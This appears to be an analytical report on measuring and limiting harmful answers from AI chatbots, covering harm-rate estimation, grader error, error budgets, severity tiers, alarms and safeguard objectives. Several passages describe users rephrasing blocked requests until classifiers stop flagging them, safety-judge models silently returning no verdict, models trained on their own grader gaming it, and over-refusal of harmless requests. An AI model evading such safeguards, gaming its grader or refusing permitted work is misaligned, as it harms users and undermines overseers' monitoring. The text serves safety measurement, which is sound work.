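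At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of any one answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The tree is far too large to search in full, but the combined probability of any harmful answers found is a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers by pushing the model's internal calculations towards harmful text. They then calculate how likely the unmodified model would be to write the same words, so even a poor search never produces a minimum above the true probability.

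This makes it possible to prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous on a given prompt, even when thousands of ordinary trials produce no harmful output. The method cannot prove that the model is safe, because the unexplored branches might contain more harm. The guarantee also depends on the classifier or person deciding which text is harmful. If the beginning of an answer is judged harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too, so a sample fraudulent email would count against the model even if the next paragraph explained how to recognise the fraud.

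Bounds for single prompts say little about the rate of harm in live traffic. The overall rate depends on how often people send each prompt:

overall rate = sum over all prompts of (share of traffic × probability of a harmful answer)

Suppose a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. If ten people a month send it, the model will produce one harmful answer every 83 years on average. If ten million do, it will produce 1,000 a month. Nobody can list all the prompts that users will send, and earlier messages in a conversation change the probabilities. The provider's filters may also stop some of the harmful answers.

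Single-prompt bounds matter more for misuse, because an attacker can choose the worst prompt and repeat it. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

### Disagreement between reviewers and errors by model graders

All these calculations depend on knowing which answers are harmful. When psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The conversations were difficult ones, and agreement on ordinary traffic would certainly be higher, but simply because few of those answers are harmful. If two reviewers each marked 0.1% of answers as harmful at random, they would agree on 99.8% of answers but would almost never mark the same ones.

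Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Jindal and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade their test conversations, and its verdicts agreed with those of three safety experts at Microsoft with a kappa above 0.8. Their conversations contained far more harm than real traffic does, so this result is little help in estimating how many false positives the grader would produce among a million harmless answers.

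Model graders make frequent measurement affordable. At Pinterest, these graders cut the cost of labelling by about 95% and allowed daily figures, where human review had allowed only monthly or quarterly ones. But the graders' errors can change without warning when a supplier updates the model. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations detected differed by more than ten percentage points between models, so the team tests every new version against examples labelled by experts. They also send a random part of each sample to human reviewers. When the measured rate jumps, they have the same items labelled again before accepting the change as real.

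An AI provider also has to keep the grader separate from the filter. If the same classifier screens answers before delivery and grades them afterwards, it will find almost no harm, because it has already blocked everything it recognises as harmful. A grader built from the same model as the chatbot could have a milder version of this problem and accept the chatbot's bad advice.

### Harm that the sample leaves out

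Some traffic never enters the sample. Microsoft, for example, lets some business customers turn off human review and the storage that goes with it. This unsampled traffic could be more harmful than the rest, since people with something to hide have a reason to prefer a service that keeps no records. Suppose customers who opt out send 20% of a provider's traffic, and reviewers find that 0.1% of the rest is harmful. If the unsampled traffic is harmful equally often, the overall rate is 0.1%. If it is harmful ten times as often, the overall rate is 0.28%, but the sample would look the same.

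A provider could have a model grade each answer and keep only the totals. This would protect customers' privacy and cover the missing 20%, but nobody could later check the grades or apply a new definition of harm to old answers. Pinterest can do both because it stores its samples for a limited time, with restricted access. However, its reviewers look at posted images, while chatbot conversations may include private details about a person's illness or marriage.

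Privacy also limits the choice of unit of measurement. Pinterest samples images without users' identities, so it can estimate what share of views went to forbidden content but not how many people saw any. Dobi and colleagues call the second measure user reach and leave it to future work. An AI provider would have the same difficulty measuring any harm that develops over weeks, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, unless it linked each person's conversations.

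Randomly sampling answers is also a poor way to find organised misuse. If a fraudster spreads a job over fifty accounts, each request may only be for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, and reviewers would correctly mark each answer as harmless. To count the fraud, the company would have to assess groups of accounts rather than single answers, and it would need a way to recognise those groups.

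Other harm happens where the provider cannot see it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. She later died. A provider's logs may show such a conversation, but when a person stops writing, the logs look the same whether she has died or lost interest. If a pensioner sends money to a fraudster, the payment would not appear in the records of the model that wrote the fraudster's email. To count injuries and losses, a company would need information from families, hospitals, banks or the police, and would still have to decide whether its model contributed.

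A further problem is that adversaries change their behaviour in response to enforcement. Meta (2026) reports that when it and others acted against scam compounds in Southeast Asia, operations appeared in other countries, and concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". On an AI service, people whose requests are blocked may rephrase them until the classifier no longer flags them.

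This can make a corrected estimate fall while harm stays the same. If attackers learn to avoid half of the detections in the earlier example, the classifier's sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%. The share of traffic it flags falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%, because most of its flags were false. But a company that still used 90% in the Rogan–Gladen formula would report that harm had halved, to 0.05%.

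Frequent checks of the classifier's sensitivity would help, but they require many harmful answers, and a random sample of 10,000 answers contains only about ten. Staff can write harmful examples and see how many the classifier catches, but those examples will mostly use tricks the staff already know.

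## Whether harm can have an error budget

A company that can estimate its rate of harm can also set a limit on it. The limit would be a harm objective, and the harm it allowed would be a kind of error budget. The case for writing one down is short:

1. A service open to millions of people does some harm, however good its safeguards are.
2. A company that knows this and keeps the service running already tolerates some amount of harm, even if nobody has written the amount down.
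3. Staff can tie decisions to a written limit, such as when to withdraw a model, but not to an unwritten one.
4. Therefore the company should write its limit down.

A large service almost certainly does some harm. If 99.9999% of a billion answers were harmless, 1,000 would still be harmful. But it doesn't necessarily do every kind of harm. A chatbot could go for years without helping anyone build a biological weapon. Treynor Sloss excepted pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from his rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target, and some harms from AI services should be exceptions too.

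The word "tolerates" is more doubtful. A town that opens a swimming pool expects accidents over the years without accepting a quota of drownings, but it does decide how many lifeguards to pay. An AI company likewise decides how many reviewers to hire and whether to let content through when a filter stops working. When it rejects a safeguard as too expensive, it accepts the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. That acceptance is enough for the argument, even if nobody approves of the harm.

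Companies can also act without a written numerical limit, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But the testers who had found the model slightly off before its release had no rule to invoke. A limit agreed in advance settles part of such a dispute before anyone knows whose launch it will delay. This works only if the company measures harm quickly enough to act on it and gives someone the authority to do so.

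The argument therefore supports a written limit for harms that are common enough to measure, but it does not show that staff should treat the limit as a budget.

### Permission and spending

Reliability teams expect to spend their error budgets. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the SRE handbook, treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team should exceed it, but not by much, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. Some teams deliberately take down a service that has been too reliable, so that it has as many errors as its target allows.

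*What 99.9% Uptime Means When Your Model Is Occasionally Wrong* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, applies error budgets to the quality of AI products. If a feature that reads invoices must be 92% accurate and is currently 94% accurate, the team can risk two percentage points of accuracy on experiments and new models.

An error budget would be a terrible way to manage harm. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a month, its objective is that no more than 0.1% of them are harmful, and the actual rate is 0.05%. The budget would allow another 500,000 harmful answers that month. A product manager could argue for a riskier model on the grounds that the current one was safer than necessary.

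The company can avoid this by treating the limit only as a maximum. Staff would still investigate complaints, repair known weaknesses and help victims even when the rate was below the limit. The company could also lower the limit whenever the rate fell, though staff who expected this might delay improvements to keep the limit easy to meet. Reviewing the limit once a year, instead of after every good month, would weaken that incentive.

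It seems plausible that people who read "within budget" every week could stop reacting to individual cases of harm, which is a reason to call the number a limit rather than a budget.

### Victims outside the service and inside the average

Google chooses an availability target partly by asking how much failure users will tolerate. Those users chose the service, benefit from its new features and can retry a request that times out. A pensioner who loses money to an email that a fraudster wrote with an AI service did not choose that service and gets nothing from it.

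Revenue is no better as a guide. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, because 0.09% more requests would succeed. By the same calculation, each of Grok's sexualised images could have counted as income. A company setting a harm objective therefore has to count the damage to victims and have someone represent people who are not its customers. That could be a safety team with a veto, outside experts or a regulator. This objection rules out the usual way of choosing a harm objective, but a company could still set one.

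An average can also hide a high rate of harm in a small group. Suppose one million of the billion answers go to people in a suicidal crisis, and 10% of those answers do harm. The 100,000 harmful answers are 0.01% of the total, a tenth of what a 0.1% objective allows. If the company applied the same objective to crisis conversations alone, it would find the rate was 100 times the limit. To do this, it would have to recognise such conversations and review enough of them.

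Averages over different kinds of harm have a similar fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give AI agents a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent scores 0.99 if it commits a minor violation, such as sorting a list wrongly, in 4% of its tasks. It gets the same score if it commits a major violation, such as deleting a customer's database, in 1% of them.

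Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score, but they leave safety out of it because averaging would hide rare disasters. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Their work covers the consequences of an agent's own mistakes, not deliberate misuse, but the reasoning applies to both.

### Losses with a budget of zero

Even a very low rate is useless as a target for catastrophic harm. A limit of one answer in a billion would allow this service to help with a biological weapon once a month, and the first such answer might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

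Google's reliability leaders have acknowledged that error budgets do not suit every loss. Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that the company's products now have "losses that must never occur—error budgets of zero". (Sloss is the Treynor Sloss who built Google's first SRE team.) They name privacy breaches, data loss and failures of regulatory compliance, and argue that Google must prevent these, not just keep them rare and repair them quickly. They discuss Google's products in general, not harmful answers from chatbots.

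Burn rate has no meaning when the error budget is zero, so a single event has to trigger the response. *Embracing Risk* describes such a case in a contacts app. Engineers should quickly repair the app if it sometimes fails to show profile pictures, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take down the entire service while they find the cause.

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a chatbot gave someone usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Under a zero budget, the engineer on call immediately switches off the feature or model version involved. Staff then search the logs for similar requests, find out how the answer got past the filter, and fix the weakness. The company resumes the service only after someone outside the team has tested the fix.

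The rule for resuming releases after a harm has to differ from the rule for outages. Under Thurgood's policy, releases resume when the service is back within its objective for the preceding four weeks. With a budget of zero, that would always take four weeks, even if the team repaired the fault on the second day. It would also let releases resume after four weeks without another harm, even if nobody had repaired anything.

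The trigger also has to be a confirmed event, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would raise about ten million false alarms a month in this service.

A fast response also cannot defend a target of zero on its own. Google makes this point about an availability target of 99.999%, where a complete outage would exhaust the error budget in 26 seconds, before most alerts could reach anyone. Engineers can design releases to slow this down. If they first release a change to 1% of users, a fault that breaks the service for all of those users takes 43 minutes to exhaust the same budget. Releasing a new model gradually would limit the number of harmful answers in the same way, though one answer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Falzone and Sloss therefore want engineers to look for hazard states, conditions in which a loss is possible but has not happened yet.

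### When nobody has seen an event

A company that has recorded no catastrophic answers may still have given some, because even a large random sample can miss rare cases.

The measurement can also fail without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested language models as safety judges that had to reply with a risk score between 0 and 1. When the researchers limited each reply to 16 tokens, the reasoning models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and no error appeared. The researchers' software treated missing scores as unsafe, but software that treated them as safe would have let every dangerous input through and reported zero violations. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models classified almost everything correctly.

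A report of zero harmful answers should therefore include how many answers received a valid verdict. Staff can also add known harmful examples to the sample and check that the judge flags them.

A deliberate search can also miss harmful text. If the search that Nazeri and colleagues designed finds none, its lower bound on the probability of harm stays at zero, which does not show that the model is safe.

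Public records suggest that incidents often trigger no monitoring alert. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed the problem. These incidents were unusually serious, so the percentage may not hold for other incidents. The collection also leaves out incidents that nobody discovered.

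### Budgets that practitioners proposed in 2026

Several writers have proposed error budgets for AI services, mostly by adapting availability targets. tianpan.co's *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems* recommends a separate budget for each type of failure, including 5% for factual errors and 0.1% for safety violations. *From Uptime to Outcomes*, a guide for developers, includes a sample specification for a support assistant that allows up to 0.2% high-severity violations. For the riskiest uses, such as medical triage and credit decisions, Bajaj allows one failure per 1,000 requests but counts each critical failure as three.

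| Proposal | Limit | What it permits in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| tianpan.co | 0.1% safety violations | 1,000,000 violations |
| *From Uptime to Outcomes* | 0.2% high-severity violations | 2,000,000 high-severity violations |
| Bajaj, riskiest uses | 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests | 333,333 critical failures |

These proposals are probably meant for smaller products. A company whose assistant gives 10,000 answers a month could have ten safety violations under the 0.1% budget, and a violation doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. But the percentages look small only because people are used to seeing them in uptime targets. Someone who receives ten answers a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a safety violation, has a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year.

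The alerts are also designed for outages. tianpan.co suggests sending them to staff when a service has used 50%, 75% and 90% of its error budget. For the large service, the first alert would come after 500,000 safety violations.

*From Uptime to Outcomes* adds a stricter rule, which blocks a release if high-severity violations increase at all. This removes the temptation to spend the budget, but it would also block many harmless changes by chance. Suppose the old and new versions both have a true violation rate of 0.2%, and the team tests each on 10,000 prompts. Each version would average 20 violations, and the new one would have more than the old one about 47% of the time.

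Bajaj's example shows how little a severe failure can count against an error budget. A credit service handles 100,000 requests a month and has one critical failure, weighted three, and one high-severity failure, weighted two. Bajaj reports that these use 50% of the budget and gives the service a warning status. But the paper's formula gives 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget and makes the service "healthy". The service could have 33 critical failures a month without exceeding its limit.

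### Severity tiers and a limit on wrongful refusals

Larger weights would help, but any single weighted total lets a company trade one kind of harm for another. Under Bajaj's weights, six fewer low-severity failures make room for one more critical failure. A better objective would have a separate limit for each tier of severity, with no transfers between them. For the service with a billion answers a month, it might look like this:

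| Tier | Example | Monthly limit | How staff would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands | 0 | Review of every credible flag; targeted searches |
| Severe | Encouraging a suicidal person to die | 100 | Confirmed cases from flags, reports and searches |
| Serious | Telling a patient to take twice the maximum dose | 10,000 | A sample weighted towards suspicious answers |
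| Minor | An unprovoked insult | 1,000,000 | A random sample |
| Wrongful refusal | Refusing to translate a nurse's question to a patient | 1,000,000 | A sample of refused requests |

The numbers are illustrations, and a company might defend quite different ones. Some people will find any limit above zero for encouraging suicide obscene. Staff should still investigate every confirmed case in that tier. At the limit of 100, individual repairs are no longer enough and the company must withdraw something.

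Severe harm is rarer than serious harm, so it has to be checked differently. To show by random sampling that serious harm affects fewer than one answer in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 answers and find none. For the severe tier, they would have to read 30 million, so the company has to count confirmed cases instead. That count falls when staff stop looking for cases, so the objective should also require a minimum amount of searching.

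Wrongful refusals need a limit because a service that refuses everything does no harm through its answers. The technical site StackPulsar suggests keeping the refusal rate between 0.5% and 5%, treating a lower rate as a sign of a safety risk and a higher one as a sign of a fault. The refusal rate is easy to measure, but the right rate depends on what people ask. A service for schoolteachers might be right to refuse almost nothing, and a service that refuses 2% of requests could be refusing the wrong ones.

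Counting refusals of harmless requests avoids both problems. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, enough to exceed the limit of one million by themselves, while its newest ones flag 0.05% of traffic and would not exceed the limit by themselves. If harm has a limit too, a team that refuses too many harmless requests can loosen its filter only until harm reaches that limit. After that, it has to build a better filter, retrain the model or restrict the product.

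### A rule for pausing and rolling back

The limits need a written policy, as an availability objective does. Thurgood's error budget policy is a good starting point, but its remedy, stopping new releases, works less well for harm than for outages. Most outages come from changes, so a service usually becomes more stable when changes stop, but a harmful model keeps giving harmful answers during a freeze. The policy must therefore let staff remove something already running.

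| Trigger | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed catastrophic case | Safety engineer on call | Switches off the affected feature or model until an outside team has tested the repair |
| A sudden surge in harm | Safety engineer on call | Reverses the latest change or tightens the filter |
| A tier exceeds its monthly limit | Head of safety | Stops releases except safety and security repairs, and restores the last version that met the limit |
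| Wrongful refusals exceed their limit | Heads of safety and product | Assign engineers to the filter, without exceeding any harm limit |
| Valid verdicts stop arriving for a day | Head of safety | Treats the objective as missed |
| Managers dispute a decision | Chief executive | Decides in writing, while the pause stays in force |

Some of Thurgood's exemptions should not apply to harm. The original policy allows a team to keep developing features if another team's service caused the outage. For harm, the team should have to respond even when an outsider with a new jailbreak caused it, because such people are part of the conditions in which the service operates. Harmful answers that the company's own testers provoke can stay out of the count, as penetration tests do in the original policy.

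Another of Thurgood's rules requires a team to give top priority in the next quarter's plan to any class of outage that uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter. This rule would work well for harm because it would catch a weakness that hurts a few people every week but never causes a surge.

The response can also be gradual. In hypothetical cases, Google Cloud first alerts the reliability engineers, who ask developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

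*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes reducing an AI agent's autonomy as its error budget runs down, so that people review more of its decisions. An agent that pays refunds could go back to drafting them for a clerk, which is often better than switching it off. But the framework also gives agents more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, which is another way of using up the budget. And it counts policy breaches in the same budget as cost overruns, so a month of low costs leaves room for more breaches.

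### An alarm that misses most surges

The rule about sudden surges depends on someone noticing them, and reviewing a sample of answers reveals them slowly. Suppose the objective allows 0.1% of answers to be harmful, and reviewers judge 100 randomly chosen answers an hour. Google's threshold for paging an engineer is a burn rate of 14.4, or 1.44% of answers here. One harmful answer in 100 is a burn rate of 10, so the sample must contain at least two to trigger an alert.

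Now a new jailbreak spreads, and the rate of harm rises to 1.44%. The chance that reviewers find no more than one harmful answer in an hour is:

0.9856¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.0144 × 0.9856⁹⁹ = 0.234 + 0.343 = 0.577

The alarm therefore has a 58% chance of missing this fourteenfold surge in any given hour. It takes about 2.4 hours on average to go off, by which time the service has given some 47,000 harmful answers. There is a 19% chance that it still has not gone off after three hours.

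Waiting for only one harmful answer would catch more surges but wake engineers constantly. Reviewing more answers works better:

| Answers reviewed per hour | Harmful answers that set off the alarm | Surges missed in any one hour | False alarms in 30 days at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23% | 69 |
| 100 | 2 | 58% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 3 |

If each answer takes one minute to review, reviewing 1,000 an hour would require 17 people working at all times. Even that sample is too small for rarer harms. If the objective were at most one harmful answer in 100,000 and reviewers read 100 answers an hour, a fourteenfold surge in harmful answers would produce one in the sample about every 69 hours.

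Faster signals are less accurate but cover all the traffic. The classifier in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, would flag about 250 answers a minute normally and about 530 during the surge. Chance alone rarely moves the number by more than 50, so an engineer could know within a minute or two that something had changed.

Most of the classifier's flags are normally false, but this does not matter for an alarm that responds to a change. A news event could also cause a jump in flags, so reviewers would read 100 of the flagged answers after a jump. About eight would normally be harmful, compared with about 57 during the surge.

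A model can also do the first review. tianpan.co (2026) recommends running rules that need little compute on all traffic, and a model judge on 5% to 10% of it or on whatever the rules flag. In this service, 5% is about 70,000 answers an hour.

None of these signals works if the software does not recognise the new harm. User reports and unusual traffic, such as the jump in Grok's image requests, may then be the first warning. For services with few requests, Google suggests generating artificial ones. A safety team could similarly send the live service a fixed set of dangerous prompts every few minutes and raise an alarm if it answered one. That would quickly reveal a broken filter, but not a jailbreak that the team had never seen. Google also warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that real users experience, so the team should exclude its test results from the measured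 rate of harm.

### Tolerable risk in aviation

Aviation has long had numerical limits for disasters. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody treats this target as making crashes acceptable, and investigators examine fatal accidents however good the industry's record is. This is some evidence that setting a limit need not make people indifferent to the victims.

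The unit makes a great difference, however. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would take a century to fly a billion. The AI service in the example gives a billion answers a month, so the same ratio of one catastrophe per billion would allow it twelve a year.

Aircraft engineers cannot confirm the target by counting crashes, because collecting enough data would take a century. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the backups for each part. AI companies cannot do a comparable calculation for a language model, because nobody knows the failure rates of its internal components. They also face attackers who search for the rare prompt that causes a failure. An AI company that adopted a one-in-a-billion target today could not show that it had met it.

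Aviation's way of choosing its target is easier to copy. A regulator sets it, rather than the airlines, which would save money if it were looser.

### Violation budgets in training and inference

Researchers have also built limits on violations into training and into how the models answer. Their results depend heavily on how violations are measured.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that reads images and text, with one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of harmless requests. Both were 10%. During training, another model scored the answers. Whenever the measured rate exceeded a limit, the software increased the penalty for that kind of answer:

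new penalty = old penalty + step size × (measured rate − limit)

The scorer ranked answers well, but it estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%. The software therefore kept increasing the penalty for refusing, although the model hardly ever refused wrongly. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, this model gave harmful help 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a model trained in the ordinary way, without limits.

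Han then corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers for each question the scorer judged. Harmful help fell to 4.8%, and wrongful refusals stayed at or below 2% on 400 harmless requests. The limits were the same in both runs, so most of the improvement came from measuring the rates correctly. A company that set a harm objective with a biased grader could make the same mistake and assign engineers to the wrong problem.

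Tighter limits reduced harm in Han's experiments but did not guarantee that a model would stay within them. In another set of runs, models trained to limits of 20%, 10% and 5% had harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on new prompts, so the last model exceeded its limit.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the rate of violations, mainly false statements, for each question as the model answers it. The system generates several answers to the same question and checks them for violations. If it can show with enough confidence that the violation rate is below the limit, it gives the user the next answer, and otherwise it gives no answer.

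This addresses the problem with averages, since a safe answer about trains cannot compensate for a dangerous one about medicine. But the number of answers needed rises steeply as the limit falls. At 95% confidence, Mohandas's formula requires about 300 answers without a violation for a limit of 10%, and about 3.4 million for a limit of 0.1%. A tighter statistical test could reduce the second figure to about 3,000, which is still far too many for one question to a chatbot.

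### Gaming the limit

Once a limit can delay a launch, people will have reasons to meet it without reducing harm. They could relax the written rules, which lowers the measured rate of violations, or add harmless traffic. Suppose a service gives 100,000 harmful answers in a billion, and the company then starts counting a billion automatic spelling corrections as answers. The rate falls from 0.01% to 0.005%, but just as many people get hurt. Measuring each product separately, and limiting the number of harmful answers as well as the rate, would prevent this.

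Severity tiers can also be manipulated, because a product manager who is close to the limit for severe harm may argue that the latest case belongs in the lower "serious" tier. Reviewers should therefore assign the tier without knowing how much of each limit remains, and they should not report to the manager whose launch depends on their decision.

Developers can unintentionally game a limit on harm if they train a model on the same grader that measures the harm. Bajaj describes earlier research in which models' scores from an automatic grader kept rising while people judged their answers to be getting worse. Han partly avoided this by using a separate judge for the final tests. That judge never supplied the training reward, but Han used its labels to choose the harmful training prompts and to correct the scorer. A company would need to keep its grader, and the cases it uses to check the grader,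 away from the staff who train the model.

A harm budget of zero gives people the strongest reason not to look for harm. If one confirmed case can get a product switched off, an employee who finds a suspicious conversation may prefer not to open it. Thurgood's policy states that it is not a punishment for missing an objective. A harm policy needs the same rule, and it should protect both the employee who reports the case and the team responsible for the model.

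## Targets for the safeguards themselves, and who owns them

A company can measure its safeguards much faster than it can measure harm. Reviewers may need hours of sampling to notice a surge in harmful answers, but software can record within seconds that a filter returned no verdict. A safeguard objective is a target for how well the safeguards run.

It cannot replace a harm objective, because a filter that never breaks down may still fail to recognise a dangerous answer. But it suits an error budget better. An unchecked answer does not in itself hurt anyone, so a team can reasonably use up part of its budget while it replaces a classifier. (Harms with a budget of zero are an exception, since one unchecked answer might be enough.)

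### Four candidate objectives

The simplest target is for the share of traffic checked:

share of traffic checked = answers with a valid verdict from the filter ÷ all answers sent to users

Under an objective of 99.99%, a service that sends a billion answers a month could send 100,000 of them unchecked. In the earlier example, a filter fails open for 43.2 minutes and a million answers go unchecked, which is ten times this budget. The burn rate is 10,000, so the budget runs out in 4.3 minutes. A company that also has an availability target, and counts refusals by a broken filter as server errors, would notice the fault whether the filter fails open or closed.

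A check by the wrong classifier still counts as a check, so the company also needs a target for the share of deployments running the right classifier. A deployment here is one model on one platform in one region. Five models on four platforms in three regions make 60 deployments, and if one runs an outdated classifier, 98.3% are correct. That deployment might handle a tenth of all traffic or almost none, so staff should also calculate the share weighted by traffic.

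Some flags need a person to read them. Suppose reviewers read 999 severe flags ten minutes after they arrive and leave one for five days. The average wait is only 17 minutes, but the forgotten flag may concern someone in danger. A limit on how long any severe flag can go unreviewed would expose the delay. Staff could meet the limit by closing flags unread, so someone else should recheck a sample of the closed ones.

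The time from detection to block depends on what counts as detection. If a classifier flags a fraudster's account at 9:00, a reviewer confirms the fraud at 15:00 and the software blocks the account at 15:05, the company could report either five minutes or just over six hours. The longer figure is more useful because the fraudster could keep using the account until it was blocked.

### Good safeguard figures and rising harm

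Suppose users make 100,000 requests a month that would lead the model to give a harmful answer, and the filter stops 90% of those answers. In April a jailbreak spreads that the classifier does not recognise, and the filter now stops only 45%:

| | Target | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic checked | At least 99.99% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Deployments with the right classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
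| Oldest unreviewed severe flag | Under 4 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Detection to block, slowest 5% excluded | Under 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Harmful answers that reach users | No safeguard target | 10,000 | 55,000 |

The service meets all four targets in both months while harm rises more than fivefold. Reviewers clear their queue faster in April because fewer attacks produce flags. None of the targets depends on whether the classifier's verdicts are right. They also would not reflect harm from answers that break no rule, such as the advice about salt substitutes.

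Conversely, a filter might be off for ten minutes without anyone asking anything dangerous. A company that tracks both harm and safeguards can tell which repair it needs. If harm rises while the safeguards run normally, researchers have to improve the classifier or the model. If the share of traffic being checked falls, engineers have to repair the service, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

### What Anthropic's job postings describe

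Anthropic has been hiring people to set and meet targets of this kind. Its June 2026 job posting for a *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards (Infrastructure & Evals)* describes a manager who will define service level objectives for "safety-critical pipelines" with the Inference and Cloud Inference teams, which run the models. The manager will also report whether the systems meet those objectives and make sure that teams write postmortems and complete the repairs they promise.

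The same person keeps the runbooks, the written instructions for handling an incident, up to date. Each type of incident needs a clear owner, and the posting names two types: wrongful account bans and the detection of child sexual abuse material. Confusion about who is in charge could lead the company to punish an innocent customer or miss a serious crime.

Anthropic's *Staff+ Site Reliability Engineer, Safeguards ML Infra*, from around August, is closer to traditional reliability work. The engineer verifies that the right safeguards are "provably live" on every model and every platform, including Amazon's and Google's clouds. Settings that once matched across two platforms can diverge, and the engineer has to find and correct the differences. A registry records which safeguard is running on which model and platform, who deployed it and when. New classifiers run on a small share of traffic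 first, and the engineer has the authority to roll them back if something looks wrong.

Anthropic's May job posting, *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards*, covers models that customers reach through other companies' clouds. The new engineer is supposed to close a "visibility gap" between that traffic and traffic on Anthropic's own platform.

| Candidate objective | Closest duty in the postings |
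|---|---|
| Share of traffic checked | Ensure that safeguards monitor every request served through cloud partners |
| Right classifier live | Keep the registry, verify each platform and remove differences in settings |
| Oldest unreviewed severe flag | Give each type of incident a clear owner; no time limit stated |
| Time from detection to block | Build controls that let staff act quickly; no time limit stated |

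A job posting shows only what a company intends an employee to do. These postings contain no target figures, and "establish and maintain SLOs" could mean that some of the objectives did not exist yet. The admissions of problems are stronger evidence than the lists of duties, because an employer has little reason to invent problems. In the June posting, the employer admits that incidents happen regularly in this work and that the consequences of a broken safety pipeline can be "invisible until someone looks closely".

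The postings also show that Anthropic limits the overhead its safeguards can add to serving, as well as setting targets for how well they run. Its posting for *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, which was online in January, covers model launches. The manager has to keep classifiers within "overhead budgets" while meeting safety requirements, and to weigh latency and false alarms against robustness during the launch.

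The launch manager also handles exemptions for business customers whose harmless requests the classifiers keep flagging. Exemptions can distort a target for the share of traffic checked. If customers with 5% of the traffic are exempt from a classifier and the company leaves them out of the calculation, it can report 100% coverage while 50 million answers a month go out without that check. The company should report the exempt share next to the main figure.

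### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic's competitors may have similar roles and internal targets, and their other public documents show parts of the same approach. Microsoft promises to detect 99% of incoming spam, with a penalty if it falls short, but this safeguard target covers email, not AI models. Azure includes an error object with each unfiltered answer, so a customer could calculate the share of its own traffic that Microsoft checked. Meta publishes the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which measures a safeguard's performance but is not a target.

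The public evidence from OpenAI is more about who receives a warning. OpenAI said in February 2026 that parents already received safety notifications about their teenagers, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These features alert someone with a strong reason to act, but OpenAI's alerts to parents later failed. A suitable objective would set a target for the share of warranted alerts that reach a parent within, say, five minutes.

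Google has published the most on finding weaknesses in a system's controls, though its examples come from ordinary software rather than AI safeguards.

### Google's hazard analysis

Falzone and Sloss explain why Google's reliability engineers wanted a new method. The engineers had relied on diagrams of how requests pass from one program to another, and some grew to more than 100 nodes. They also explained each outage as a chain of failures, but such a chain has no natural beginning. An outage could have begun when the servers stopped, when someone changed a limit, or when a programmer wrote the bug. Studying past outages also does little to prevent new kinds.

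Google therefore adopted Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats every accident as a failure to control the system. According to Google, engineers look for risks in advance with one method based on the model, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and analyse incidents afterwards with another, CAST.

In this model a controller can be a program, a person or a whole team. It needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how the system works, and a way to observe the system's state. Nolan fits the familiar terms "objective" and "indicator" into this model. An objective defines the state the controller should maintain, and an indicator shows whether the system is in that state.

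STPA then asks how each action by a controller could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not take an action that safety requires.
- It takes an incorrect or inadequate action.
- It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

An unsafe action puts the system into a hazard state, where a loss becomes possible. The loss may not come for weeks, and engineers can prevent it if they notice the hazard in time.

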